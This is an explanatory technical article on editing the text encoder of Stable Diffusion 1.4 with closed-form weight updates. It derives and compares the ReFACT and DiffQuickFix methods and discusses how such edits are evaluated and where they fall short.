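# Editing the text encoder to remove or change concepts in text-to-image models

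## What does the text encoder do, and why edit it?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It usually consists of two main neural networks. The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers), and the denoiser uses those vectors to turn random noise into an image step by step. Changing the weights of either network can stop the model from producing a certain painter's style, or make it show a different person for the same title. The style, object, person or fact being removed or changed is called a concept. Since 2023, several research groups have changed only the text encoder, without the usual training. They specify what one layer should output for a few phrases and compute the new weights from a formula. Researchers call this a closed-form edit.

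Two early methods of this kind, ReFACT and DiffQuickFix, edit Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model from 2022. The model is old, but its design is simple and its parts are easy to tell apart.

### From prompt to image

Given the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000. It adds a start token at the beginning and an end-of-sequence token at the end, then pads the sequence to 77 tokens. If each of the eight words becomes one token, 67 positions remain, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills with more copies of the end-of-sequence token.

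The 77 tokens, each now a vector, enter the text encoder. This is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Stable Diffusion's developers used the pretrained encoder and kept its weights fixed, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group that published the model. The encoder has twelve blocks, each with two layers. The first, self-attention, moves information between positions, so the vector at "Gogh" can include information from the vector at "Van". The second, a feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After twelve blocks, each token still has one vector, but most of these vectors now depend on the words around them.

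*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a design in which a separate network compresses images into a much smaller grid, and the denoiser works on that grid instead of on pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the grid is one eighth as wide and high as the image, so a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position. Generation starts from pure noise on the grid. At each step the denoiser estimates the remaining noise, and the sampling procedure removes part of it. The denoiser makes this estimate twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the procedure amplifies the difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely. After the last step a decoder turns the grid into the finished image.

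The prompt enters the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Each position on the grid supplies a query vector, and each token supplies two vectors that the layer computes from the text encoder's output $c$:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,c,\quad V=W_V\,c$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's internal state at step $t$ and $d$ is the length of the query vectors. The better a position's query matches a token's $K$ vector, the more of that token's $V$ vector that position receives. A patch of sky might take a good deal from "Gogh" and little from "house". *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes these layers at four resolutions, from 64 down to 8. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DiffQuickFix, lists sixteen of them. Each layer has its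 own $W_K$ and $W_V$, but all sixteen use the same text vectors $c$, which do not change between steps.

### Causal attention and the end-of-sequence token

Self-attention in CLIP's text encoder is causal, meaning that a mask blocks information from later positions. The vector at "house" is therefore identical whether the prompt goes on with Van Gogh or with Monet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, explains that the mask kept open the option of starting from an existing language model or adding a language-modelling task later. As a side effect, meaning accumulates towards the end of the sequence, as *STEDiff* (2026) also observes. "Gogh" is the first position at which the painter's full name is available. The end-of-sequence token comes after every word, so it can gather information from all of them.

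CLIP's training strengthens this effect. For each caption, training compared only the vector at the end-of-sequence token with the vectors of the matching image and many other images, and adjusted the weights to make the matching pair the most similar. The objective did not apply directly to the vectors at the other positions, yet Stable Diffusion passes all 77 vectors to the denoiser.

The image seems to depend more on the end-of-sequence and padding vectors than on the word vectors. In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) replaced some of the vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with zeros. When they kept only the word vectors, similarity to the original image fell to 0.04, on a scale where they count 0.5 as a near copy. When they zeroed the word vectors and kept the rest, similarity was 0.42 and the composition stayed mostly the same.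 Their main test set consisted of prompts that make the model reproduce a training image, so the dependence may be weaker for ordinary prompts. However, *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) found a similar pattern on a broader set of 3,000 prompt pairs. Swapping the end-of-sequence vectors within each pair, while leaving the words in place, showed that the end-of-sequence vector determined the image's overall content, especially its shapes.

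Padding matters in Stable Diffusion 1.4 because the padding vectors also take in information from the prompt. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that CLIP's text encoder has no mask to prevent this. The padding repeats the end-of-sequence token, so the denoiser receives dozens of near-duplicates of the summary vector. In Stable Diffusion 2, *Padding Tone* (2025) found that the padding vectors on their own produced images with almost no relation to the prompt. Kim and No attribute this difference from version 1.4 to a different padding token in version 2.1.

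A change at one token position spreads to others. If an edit alters the vector at "Gogh" in an early or middle block, self-attention in the later blocks carries the change into the end-of-sequence and padding vectors, which the denoiser also uses. Editing methods therefore concentrate on the last subject token, the final token of the phrase that names the concept.

### Removing a concept and altering one

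People edit the text encoder either to remove a concept or to change it. Removal means that the model no longer produces, for example, Van Gogh's style, whatever it produces instead. Basu and colleagues want to remove copyrighted styles and trademarked objects, and the people most likely to ask for this are artists, rights holders and the companies that answer to them. When a concept is changed, the replacement matters too. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) uses the prompt "The President of the United States", for which Stable Diffusion drew Donald Trump before the edit and Joe Biden after it. The edited answer has since gone out of date as well, which supports the case for making models easy to update. The model's provider wants this kind of edit because the alternatives are expensive retraining or relying on users to write the correct name into every prompt. Changes can also be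 smaller, such as making roses blue by default.

Removing a concept and altering one look much alike inside the encoder, because it has to output some vector for "Van Gogh" even after the edit. A removal therefore maps the concept to something more generic. After Basu and colleagues removed several concepts, including the film robot R2D2, prompts for R2D2 gave generic robots. To succeed, a removal only has to make the old concept disappear, while an alteration also has to make the new one appear.

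### A matrix as a store of keys and values

Closed-form edits treat a weight matrix as a store of keys and values. A matrix $W$ takes an input vector $k$, the key, and returns an output vector $v = Wk$, the value. For example, if prompts about the President always produce roughly the same input at some layer, and the output carries the information that leads to Trump's face, then that input is the key and that output is the value. These are different from the keys and values in attention. ReFACT applies this view to the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, and DiffQuickFix applies it to the output matrix of a self-attention layer. A single matrix uses the same weights for a great many keys, so it can map most of them to their values only approximately.

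It is not settled whether networks store facts in this form. Arad and colleagues present it as one hypothesis among several, and mention a rival in which the two feed-forward matrices together make up the memory. The algebra of the edit is the same whichever hypothesis is correct, but the edit's usefulness may depend on the answer.

To give the key $k$ a new value $v^*$, one looks for a matrix $W$ that makes $Wk$ close to $v^*$ while staying close to the old matrix $W_0$. As a least-squares problem this means minimising $\|Wk-v^*\|^2+\lambda\|W-W_0\|^2$, where the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily departures from the old weights count. The expression is quadratic in $W$, so nobody has to search for the minimum by trial and gradual improvement. For a single key it is

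$$W = W_0 + \frac{(v^*-W_0k)\,k^\top}{\lambda+\|k\|^2}$$

The bracketed term is the correction, which is the new value minus what the old matrix returned. The factor $k^\top$ determines how much of it each input receives. For any other input $x$, the output shifts by the correction multiplied by $k^\top x/(\lambda+\|k\|^2)$. If $x$ is at right angles to $k$, the output does not change. If $\lambda$ is small, an input whose overlap with $k$ is a tenth of $\|k\|^2$ receives about a tenth of the correction. So the concepts most at risk of damage are those whose keys resemble the edited one. With several pairs of keys and values, the solution involves inverting a matrix, but the principle is the same.

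### The case for the encoder, and a first doubt

The simplest reason to edit the text encoder is its size. CompVis puts the denoiser at 860 million parameters and the text encoder at 123 million, and an edit changes only a small part of the encoder. ReFACT changes 0.24% of the whole model's parameters, compared with 1.95% for TIME, an earlier closed-form edit to the cross-attention layers. However, every prompt passes through the edited matrix, so changing few weights does not guarantee a small effect.

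The evidence that editing the encoder saves computation is stronger. Methods that fine-tune the denoiser generate training images and repeatedly backpropagate through that large network. An encoder edit needs no gradients through the denoiser, and Basu and colleagues report that DiffQuickFix takes under a second, about a thousand times faster than the fine-tuning methods they compared it with. Closed-form edits to the denoiser, such as TIME and its successor UCE, also avoid this computation, so the encoder's speed advantage is only over fine-tuning.

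The third argument is that all sixteen cross-attention layers compute their $K$ and $V$ vectors from the same text vectors. Changing those text vectors once therefore affects every layer at every step, whereas editing cross-attention requires changing the $W_K$ and $W_V$ matrices in each layer.

Editing the text encoder may not fully remove a concept, because the denoiser learned what a Van Gogh looks like from a huge number of images, and the edit doesn't change the denoiser. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the concept is still there and that a suitably optimised prompt might bring it out. In one of their experiments, they took the activations of a single denoiser layer from a normal run, inserted them into a second run, and replaced the text vectors in all later cross-attention layers with random noise. For some layers the right object still appeared, so the denoiser may need little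 from the text. Ordinary prompts can also get around an edit. "Starry Night painting" shares no token with "Van Gogh", and Basu and colleagues list it as a prompt that their removal did not handle.

### How researchers score an edit

Arad and colleagues use three measures from earlier work on model editing. Their example is an edit that changes "The Prince of Wales" from Prince Charles to Prince William.

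- **Efficacy** is how often the edit shows in images made from the edited prompt itself. Of all the images for "The Prince of Wales", how many show William?
- **Generality** (or generalisation) is how often it shows for related prompts that played no part in the edit, such as "The Prince of Wales in the park".
- **Specificity** is how often prompts that should not change keep their old result. "Prince Harry" should still give Harry.

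They generate 25 images per prompt, each from a different random seed, and use a CLIP model to determine which of two names fits each image better. None of the three metrics means much alone. On their test set of roles and appearances, the unedited model has a specificity of 99% even though its efficacy is 1%. Specificity also depends on which unrelated prompts the testers choose, and prompts far removed from the edited concept make any method look better than it is.

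The CLIP score is cruder and more widely used. It measures how similar CLIP's vector for an image is to CLIP's vector for a text, and some papers multiply it by 100. Images should score low against the old concept after a removal and high against the new concept after an alteration. When Basu and colleagues updated outdated facts, such as who the American president is, the score against the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the score against the intended one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Differences of a few hundredths are typical, so a score is hard to interpret without the unedited model's score for comparison.

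FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures general image quality. A fixed image-recognition network extracts features from a set of generated images and a set of real photographs, and FID is the distance between the two sets of features, each summarised by its mean and spread. A lower FID is better. Using captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Arad and colleagues obtained 12.67 for unedited Stable Diffusion and 17.56 after edits with TIME on their test set. Some of these edits had left the model producing incoherent pictures. FID can detect that kind of general breakdown, but it would barely change if an edit ruined only the images for prompts that mention Monet, since few everyday captions mention him.

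## How does ReFACT rewrite an association in the encoder?

ReFACT adapts ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for editing language models. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They changed individual facts in GPT-2 XL, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, by rewriting one weight matrix. After one such edit, the model wrote that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Arad and colleagues kept ROME's algebra but redesigned the step that relied on predicting the next word, which CLIP's text encoder does not do. They released ReFACT in June 2023 and published the final version a year later at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

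An edit starts from three inputs. The edit prompt names what should change, such as "The President of the United States". The target, "Joe Biden", is what the model should draw instead, given as text or a picture. The source, "Donald Trump", is what the model draws now. ReFACT uses the source as an example to steer away from, and the tests check whether the edited model still draws it.

ReFACT changes one matrix, the second one in a single feed-forward layer. Arad and colleagues chose the layer by trial on a validation set, using layer 7 for one test set and layer 9 for another. In CLIP's text encoder, this matrix maps a vector of 3,072 numbers to one of 768, so it has about 2.4 million entries. ReFACT finds a key and a value, then computes the new matrix from them.

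### Choosing the key

The key is the vector that enters the matrix at the last subject token. It varies with the words before the subject, because self-attention has already mixed information from those words into it. Arad and colleagues therefore run several prompts that contain the subject, such as "An image of the President of the United States", and average the vectors at that token.

Meng and colleagues tested this averaging in GPT-2 XL by putting twenty short random texts in front of the subject and averaging over them. Without these texts, their combined score for the edit fell from 89.2 to 86.1, while adding more or longer ones made almost no difference. However, the new matrix returns the chosen value exactly for the average key, and a real prompt's key differs slightly from that average, so the prompt gets the value only approximately.

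The choice of token also comes from Meng and colleagues. They found that feed-forward layers in the middle of GPT-2 XL mattered most for recalling a fact when they processed the last token of the subject's name. There were exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the first word led the model to Microsoft. Arad and colleagues hypothesize that the finding also holds for CLIP.

ReFACT's running example gives "President" as the last subject token, although "of the United States" follows it. Because attention in CLIP is causal, the vector at "President" is the same in "The President of the United States" and "The President of France", so an edit keyed to that position would change both presidents. An edit keyed to "States" could change one without the other. The problem doesn't arise in phrases such as "Canada's Prime Minister", where the country comes first.

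### Searching for the value

The value is harder to find, since nobody knows in advance which 768 numbers at a middle layer will make the finished prompt mean "Joe Biden". To find them, Arad and colleagues run the edit prompt through the encoder and replace the layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $v$. The later blocks carry this change into the end-of-sequence vector. They then adjust $v$ until the end-of-sequence vector resembles the one the unedited encoder gives for "Joe Biden".

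Resemblance to the target is only half of the objective. The search also uses negative examples, which are the source and some unrelated captions such as "A cat". The first version of the paper writes the objective as

$$v^*=\arg\min_v\;\frac{\exp d\big(E(t),\,E_v(x_1)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp d\big(E(t),\,E_v(x_j)\big)}$$

Here $E(t)$ is the end-of-sequence vector of the target, $E_v(x)$ is the end-of-sequence vector of a text $x$ when $v$ replaces the layer's output, and $d$ is the L2 (straight-line) distance. The text $x_1$ is the edit prompt, and $x_2$ to $x_N$ are the negative examples. The ratio is small when the edit prompt is much closer to the target than the negative examples are. Arad and colleagues describe the aim slightly differently, as a vector for the edit prompt close to "Joe Biden" and far from "Donald Trump" and "A cat".

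The search uses gradients to update only the 768 numbers in $v$, while the encoder's weights stay fixed. It takes at most 100 steps and stops early once the target's probability under the contrastive objective reaches 0.99. Arad and colleagues found that a high threshold is worth the extra steps because it brings the images closer to the intended result.

The objective uses only the end-of-sequence vector, although the denoiser receives all 77 vectors. This may matter little, because the same change also reaches the padding vectors, and in Kim and No's experiments the padding and end-of-sequence vectors together had more influence than the word vectors.

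ReFACT's objective, unlike ROME's, has no term that preserves the subject's other attributes. In ROME, Meng and colleagues make the new fact likely but also penalise any change in how the model continues a phrase like "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower after the edit moves it to Rome. The missing term does no harm when the edit replaces one office-holder with another, but it may partly explain why ReFACT changes too much of a face when the edit concerns a single feature. Arad and colleagues leave the cause open.

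### Deriving the new matrix

Given $k$ and $v$, ReFACT needs a matrix that maps $k$ to $v$ and otherwise behaves like the old one. Meng and colleagues find this matrix as follows, building on earlier work on editing image generators.

Suppose the old matrix $W$ stores many pairs. Their keys form the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values the columns of $V$, and $W$ fits them as well as any matrix can, in the sense that it minimises $\|WK-V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

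$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

The new matrix should minimise the same error, but under the condition that $W_{\text{new}}k=v$. The standard tool for a minimum with a condition is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$ with one entry for each of the outputs. One looks for the point where the derivative of

$$\tfrac12\|W_{\text{new}}K-V\|^2-\Lambda^\top(W_{\text{new}}k-v)$$

with respect to $W_{\text{new}}$ is zero, which gives

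$$W_{\text{new}}KK^\top = VK^\top+\Lambda k^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from this one removes $V$. With the abbreviation $C=KK^\top$, what remains is $(W_{\text{new}}-W)\,C=\Lambda k^\top$. If $C$ has an inverse, then, since $C$ is symmetric,

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top$$

The condition fixes $\Lambda$. Multiplying both sides by $k$ and setting the result equal to $v$ yields

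$$\Lambda=\frac{v-Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

Because $V$ has dropped out, the edit can be computed without knowing the layer's existing values. The formula uses only the old matrix, the new pair, and $C$, which summarises the keys that the layer usually receives.

The derivation assumes that $W$ was the best possible fit to a set of pairs. CLIP wasn't trained that way, but the formula doesn't need the assumption. For any $W$, minimising $\|(W_{\text{new}}-W)K\|^2$ over all matrices that send $k$ to $v$ leads to the same equation, so the update makes the smallest total squared change to the layer's outputs for the existing keys. The update is therefore sensible even if the encoder doesn't store facts as keys and values, as long as small changes in the layer's outputs lead to small changes in the images.

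The term added to $W$ is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. A matrix of this form has rank one, which is where ROME gets its name. For any input $x$, the output changes by

$$(v-Wk)\cdot\frac{(C^{-1}k)^\top x}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

Here too, the fraction is the share of the correction that $x$ receives. The edit pushes every input along the same line, forwards or backwards, by different amounts. At this layer, an edit from Trump to Biden can therefore disturb another prompt only by adding or subtracting a portion of that change.

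### What C does

The simpler formula in the previous section had $k$ where this one has $C^{-1}k$. An example with two dimensions shows the difference. Let the old matrix be the identity, so that each input comes out unchanged, and let

$$k=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The 0.6 in $C$ means that the first and second coordinates of the existing keys tend to be large together, so many keys point up and to the right and few point down and to the right.

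Inverting $C$ gives $C^{-1}k=(1.5625,\,-0.9375)$. The correction $v-Wk$ is $(-1,\,1)$, so $\Lambda=(-0.64,\,0.64)$, and the new matrix is

$$W_{\text{new}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1&0.6\\1&-0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.6\\1&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Its first column is $(0,1)$, so the edited key now returns $v$ exactly. The table shows how the edit affects two other inputs of the same length. The quantity $x^\top Cx$ measures how strongly the existing keys align with an input $x$. The third column gives the shift if $C$ were replaced with the identity, which treats all directions alike.

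| Input $x$ | $x^\top Cx$ | Shift when all directions count alike | Shift with $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1.00 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a common key | 1.58 | (−0.6, 0.6) | (−0.12, 0.12) |
| (0.8, −0.6), a rare key | 0.42 | (−0.8, 0.8) | (−1.16, 1.16) |

Although the common key overlaps a good deal with the edited one, $C$ cuts the common key's shift from 0.6 to 0.12 in each coordinate. But it increases the rare key's shift from 0.8 to 1.16, which is more than the edited key itself moves. The total squared disturbance over all existing keys, which the update is designed to keep small, falls from 2 to 1.28. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which $C^{-1}$ suppresses directions where many existing keys lie and amplifies the sparse ones.

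The text used to estimate $C$ determines which keys count as common. Arad and colleagues used Wikipedia. Meng and colleagues also used Wikipedia for GPT-2 XL. They ran randomly chosen articles through the model and collected 100,000 key vectors, one per token, without singling out names or subjects. $C$ has to be estimated only once per layer, and its overall scale does not matter because it cancels in the formula.

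$C$ is estimated from an encyclopedia, which is a reasonable sample of English but not of what people type into an image generator. Very frequent words make up much of the text, so $C$ protects them better than painters' names or strings of style words, which are a small part of it. "Prince Harry", a prompt that should survive an edit to "The Prince of Wales", contributes next to nothing to the estimate. $C$ may protect or expose such a neighbour, depending on where its key lies. Estimating $C$ from image captions would be an obvious thing to try, and would at least match the protection to the prompts that matter.

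Some protection is possible without $C$. In *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment*, He, Zhang and Zhao (2024) leave the matrices unchanged and train only a word's input vector, which has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Prompts without that word are guaranteed to produce exactly the same images as before, which no edit to a shared matrix can guarantee. This guarantee is more useful for single nouns such as "rose" than for titles, because retraining the vector for "President" to mean Joe Biden would affect every prompt about any president.

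### How much of the method is closed-form

ReFACT computes the key with a few runs of the encoder, finds the value by gradient optimisation, and then computes the new matrix with one formula. Arad and colleagues name the optimisation as the reason their method is relatively slow. An edit typically takes up to two minutes on a single NVIDIA A40, a graphics card for data centres. TIME, the earlier method that edits the cross-attention layers, has no such optimisation step.

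ReFACT still counts as a closed-form edit in the sense used here, because gradients don't change the weights. The search only finds a value, and the formula then determines how the matrix changes to accommodate it, using $C$ to protect the other keys. If the weights were trained by gradient descent instead, the resulting matrix would depend on the number of steps, and nothing would protect the other keys unless the training data included examples of them.

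This kind of method can also take much less than two minutes. Meng and colleagues report about two seconds per edit for GPT-2 XL, a much larger network than CLIP's text encoder, with a search of at most 20 steps. The difference hardly matters to someone correcting a handful of outdated facts, but a provider with thousands of requests would need more than a day per thousand edits at two minutes each. Arad and colleagues made up to 90 edits in one model, one after another.

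### Text or image, and other choices

Arad and colleagues tried several variants of the search. Most of the comparisons come from preliminary experiments or sets of example images, so they are more useful for understanding the design than for measuring how well it works.

The target can be an image because CLIP's two encoders place matching texts and pictures close together. The image encoder turns a photograph of Joe Biden into a vector, which the search can use as a target just as it uses the vector for his name. A picture can also show details that are hard to put into words. If a new actor takes over a television character, a still from the show includes the new version's costume and make-up, which the actor's name does not describe.

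An image target can transfer unwanted properties along with the intended one. When Arad and colleagues edited "A doctor" towards a photograph of a female doctor, the model produced women with similar hair, skin colour and poses, because the search had no information about which property of the photograph to copy. Text targets generalised better and gave more varied images of higher quality. They also worked better for well-known people, whose names CLIP already represents well.

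An alternative objective dropped the negative examples and only minimised the distance between the edit prompt's vector and the target's, but it was less effective. This is probably because "Donald Trump" and "Joe Biden" already have fairly similar vectors, as both are names of American presidents. A search that only moves towards one of them can stop at a point that is still close to the other.

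ReFACT also compares two ways of measuring the distance between vectors. Cosine similarity, which CLIP's own training used, considers only their direction, while L2 distance also takes their lengths into account. L2 did better in all the paper's experiments. The paper links this result to the goal of the edit, which is to make the encoder produce the target's vector itself. The denoiser takes that vector as input, and a vector with the same direction but a different length would be a different input.

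### Fine-tuning, and people the model does not know

As a baseline, Arad and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the new fact, which made it forget other concepts. This is a common risk when a network trains on very few examples, because the training objective covers only the new answer. The rank-one update, by contrast, minimises the change to other keys.

ReFACT can only redirect a prompt to something the model can already draw, a limitation that fine-tuning on photographs does not share. If a country elects someone who was unknown when the training images were collected, the model does not associate the new president's name with a particular face, so making "The President" equivalent to that name achieves nothing. An image target does not solve this, because the denoiser still has to turn the resulting vector into a face it has never learned.

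For such cases Arad and colleagues combine ReFACT with DreamBooth, a 2022 method that fine-tunes a model on a few photographs of a person or object to tie that subject to a chosen word. DreamBooth adds the face to the model, and ReFACT links the office to it. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing*, consider this the most efficient arrangement, because a new face and a change of fact often need to be added at different times. A model may be able to depict a politician years before the politician takes office. However, the combined procedure loses the encoder edit's saving in computation, because DreamBooth trains the denoiser.

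### The RoAD dataset

To test edits of this kind, Arad and colleagues built the Roles and Appearances Dataset (RoAD). The test set that came with TIME covers default attributes, with edits such as making bears polar bears or roses blue, so the target is always the original object with something added. RoAD's edits are complete replacements. It contains 100 edits, with 90 for testing and 10 for validation, which is used to choose settings such as the layer.

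Each entry has an edit prompt, a source, a target, five positive prompts to measure generality, and five negative prompts to measure specificity. The Prince of Wales edit is one such entry.

An edit should have different effects on the two kinds of entries, roles and appearances. Roles are positions or parts that a person fills, including politicians, musicians and fictional characters such as Forrest Gump. After a role is edited, the source should stay the same, so the prompt "Donald Trump" should still produce Donald Trump even though "The President of the United States" no longer does. Appearances concern the whole look of an object, as when an apple becomes an avocado. The edit prompt and the source are then the same word, so none of the old association should remain, but neighbouring concepts should be unchanged. After the apple edit, "An apple and a lemon" gave an avocado and a lemon.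 In an example on their project page, Arad and colleagues turned "A lamp" into a lava lamp, and the model could still draw a light bulb.

Many of these edits are deliberately false, which helps because the unedited model cannot already give the new answer. ReFACT reached 93% efficacy on the RoAD test set, and its edits often carried over to new wordings. For example, after Arad and colleagues edited the model to make Beyoncé the Prime Minister of Canada, the prompt "Canada's PM giving a speech" produced an image of her speaking in front of a Canadian flag, even though the edit prompt had spelled out "Prime Minister".

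Gu and colleagues doubt that such tests show as much as they seem to, first because the usual positive prompts repeat the edit prompt and add a setting. When they edited "the president of the United States" and then asked for "the American president", the portrait was distorted and didn't resemble the one for the original phrase. They conclude that the edits often change how the model responds to a particular phrase without changing what it associates with the office.

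CLIP's architecture strengthens this objection. Its attention is causal, so if a positive prompt only adds words after the subject, as "The Prince of Wales in the park" does, the key at "Wales" is identical to the key in the edit prompt, and the edited matrix returns the same vector for both. Such prompts test whether the later blocks preserve the change in a longer sentence, but not whether the key was general enough. A paraphrase such as "The American president" does test this, because it has a different key. By the formula above, it receives only a share of the correction, and a vector somewhere between Trump and Biden could explain the distorted face.

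The second objection is that the scoring is too lenient. It only compares how well two names fit an image according to CLIP, so an image that looks like neither Biden nor Trump can pass if it looks slightly less like Trump. Gu and colleagues propose a stricter rule. They generate images of the target with the unedited model, for example from the prompt "Joe Biden", and compute their CLIP scores. An image from the edited model must then score at least the mean of those scores minus two standard deviations. On ReFACT's images for RoAD, the stricter rule agreed more often than the original one with Qwen-VL-Max, a vision-language model that is good at recognising celebrities, and labels from human annotators showed a consistent pattern. ReFACT's published efficacy therefore probably overstates how often the right person appears, but the comparison with other methods under the same rule is less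 affected.

Gu and colleagues also built CAKE, a 100-entry dataset meant to replace RoAD, adding paraphrases and prompts that name two edited people. When a prompt named two, edited models often updated only one. Their remedy leaves the model's weights unchanged. A language model checks each prompt against a list of edits and rewrites "the American president reading a book" as "Joe Biden reading a book" before it reaches the encoder. They report better overall results than with the editing methods they tested, including ReFACT's. This is a serious alternative to editing the encoder for a provider who runs the model on its own servers and only wants to keep the model's facts up to date. It doesn't help a provider who publishes the weights, since anyone who downloads them can leave out the rewriting step.

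## How does DiffQuickFix remove a concept with one matrix?

DiffQuickFix skips ReFACT's slowest step, the search for a value. To remove Van Gogh's style, it changes the weights of one layer of the text encoder so that the layer's output for "Van Gogh" nearly matches its existing output for "painting". Basu and colleagues, from the University of Maryland and Adobe Research, presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

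DiffQuickFix edits the text encoder's first self-attention layer. Basu and colleagues chose this layer by causal tracing. They corrupted the prompt, then restored one internal state at a time to see which one brought the image back. The same edit at later attention layers barely changed the images.

### Reading the key and the value off the layer

A self-attention layer in this encoder has four weight matrices. Three of them are used to compute a vector of 768 numbers for each token, which is a weighted blend of information from that token and the tokens before it. The fourth matrix, $W_{out}$, multiplies this vector to give the layer's output. DiffQuickFix changes only $W_{out}$, which has about 590,000 entries. In *Interpretable Generative AI*, the slides of a talk on the method, Basu puts this at 0.06% of the model's parameters, a quarter of the share that ReFACT changes.

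An edit starts from two short texts, one for the concept and one for its replacement. With "Van Gogh" and "painting", it goes as follows:

1. Run "Van Gogh" through the encoder as far as the first self-attention layer, and record the vector that enters $W_{out}$ at "Gogh". This is the key $k$.
2. Run "painting" through the same layer, and record the vector that leaves $W_{out}$ at "painting". This is the value $v$.
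3. Compute a new $W_{out}$ that maps $k$ close to $v$.

With a specific name as the replacement text, the same procedure can also update "the British monarch" from Queen Elizabeth to Charles.

The edit replaces only what this one layer contributes at "Gogh". CLIP's text encoder adds each layer's output to that layer's input, so after the edit the position holds the original vector for "Gogh" plus what the layer would have added for "painting". This sum is not the same as the vector for "painting", and it keeps some trace of the name. We can't tell from the algebra whether the later layers will use that trace, so we have to check the generated images.

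### Deriving the formula

Write $W'$ for the old output matrix and $W$ for the new one. Given $N$ pairs of keys and values, Basu and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|Wk_i-v_i\|^2+\lambda\|W-W'\|^2$$

This is the least-squares problem from the opening section, extended to several pairs, with $\lambda$ greater than zero. Without the second term, the problem would have infinitely many solutions for a single pair, because many matrices map one vector to another but map other vectors differently.

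To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero and divide by two:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wk_i-v_i)k_i^\top+\lambda(W-W')=0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W$ on the left gives

$$W\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{N}k_ik_i^\top\Big)=\lambda W'+\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_ik_i^\top$$

The matrix in brackets always has an inverse. Multiplying it by any non-zero vector $x$ from both sides gives $\lambda\|x\|^2+\sum_i(k_i^\top x)^2$, which is greater than zero. The solution is therefore unique:

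$$W=\Big(\lambda W'+\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_ik_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{N}k_ik_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

Because the formula sums over concepts, one calculation can handle many of them. Basu and colleagues removed ten concepts at once, and in another test they removed the styles of fifty artists.

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) had already used this objective and its solution for TIME, which edits the denoiser. TIME pairs each token of the old prompt with the same token in the new one, such as "roses" in "a pack of roses" with "roses" in "a pack of blue roses". It therefore suits edits that add something to an object. DiffQuickFix pairs only the last subject tokens, so the two texts need not share any words.

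### What the edit does to other keys

For a single pair, the solution reduces to the one-key formula in the opening section, so the output for any key $q$ moves by

$$Wq-W'q=(v-W'k)\,\frac{k^\top q}{\lambda+\|k\|^2}$$

For the edited key itself, the fraction is $\|k\|^2/(\lambda+\|k\|^2)$, which is less than one, so the edited matrix does not quite map the key to its new value. ReFACT's formula maps it exactly.

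The two-dimensional example from the section on ReFACT shows how the methods differ. The old matrix is again the identity, with $k=(1,0)$, $v=(0,1)$ and $\lambda=0.1$, so the correction $v-W'k$ is $(-1,1)$. For the bystander $q=(0.6,\,0.8)$, the overlap $k^\top q$ is 0.6, and dividing it by 1.1 gives 0.55. The bystander's output therefore moves by $(-0.55,\,0.55)$, more than four times as far as under ReFACT. Each number in the table is the size of the shift in either coordinate.

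| Input | ReFACT, with $C$ | DiffQuickFix, $\lambda=0.1$ | DiffQuickFix, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| (0.6, 0.8), a common key | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| (0.8, −0.6), a rare key | 1.16 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

Unlike ReFACT's $C$, DiffQuickFix's $\lambda$ doesn't account for how common each key is, and it penalises a change to any part of the matrix equally. DiffQuickFix therefore damages rare keys less than ReFACT does, because $C$ shifts the damage towards them. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the DiffQuickFix update for one pair becomes ReFACT's update with $C$ replaced by the identity.

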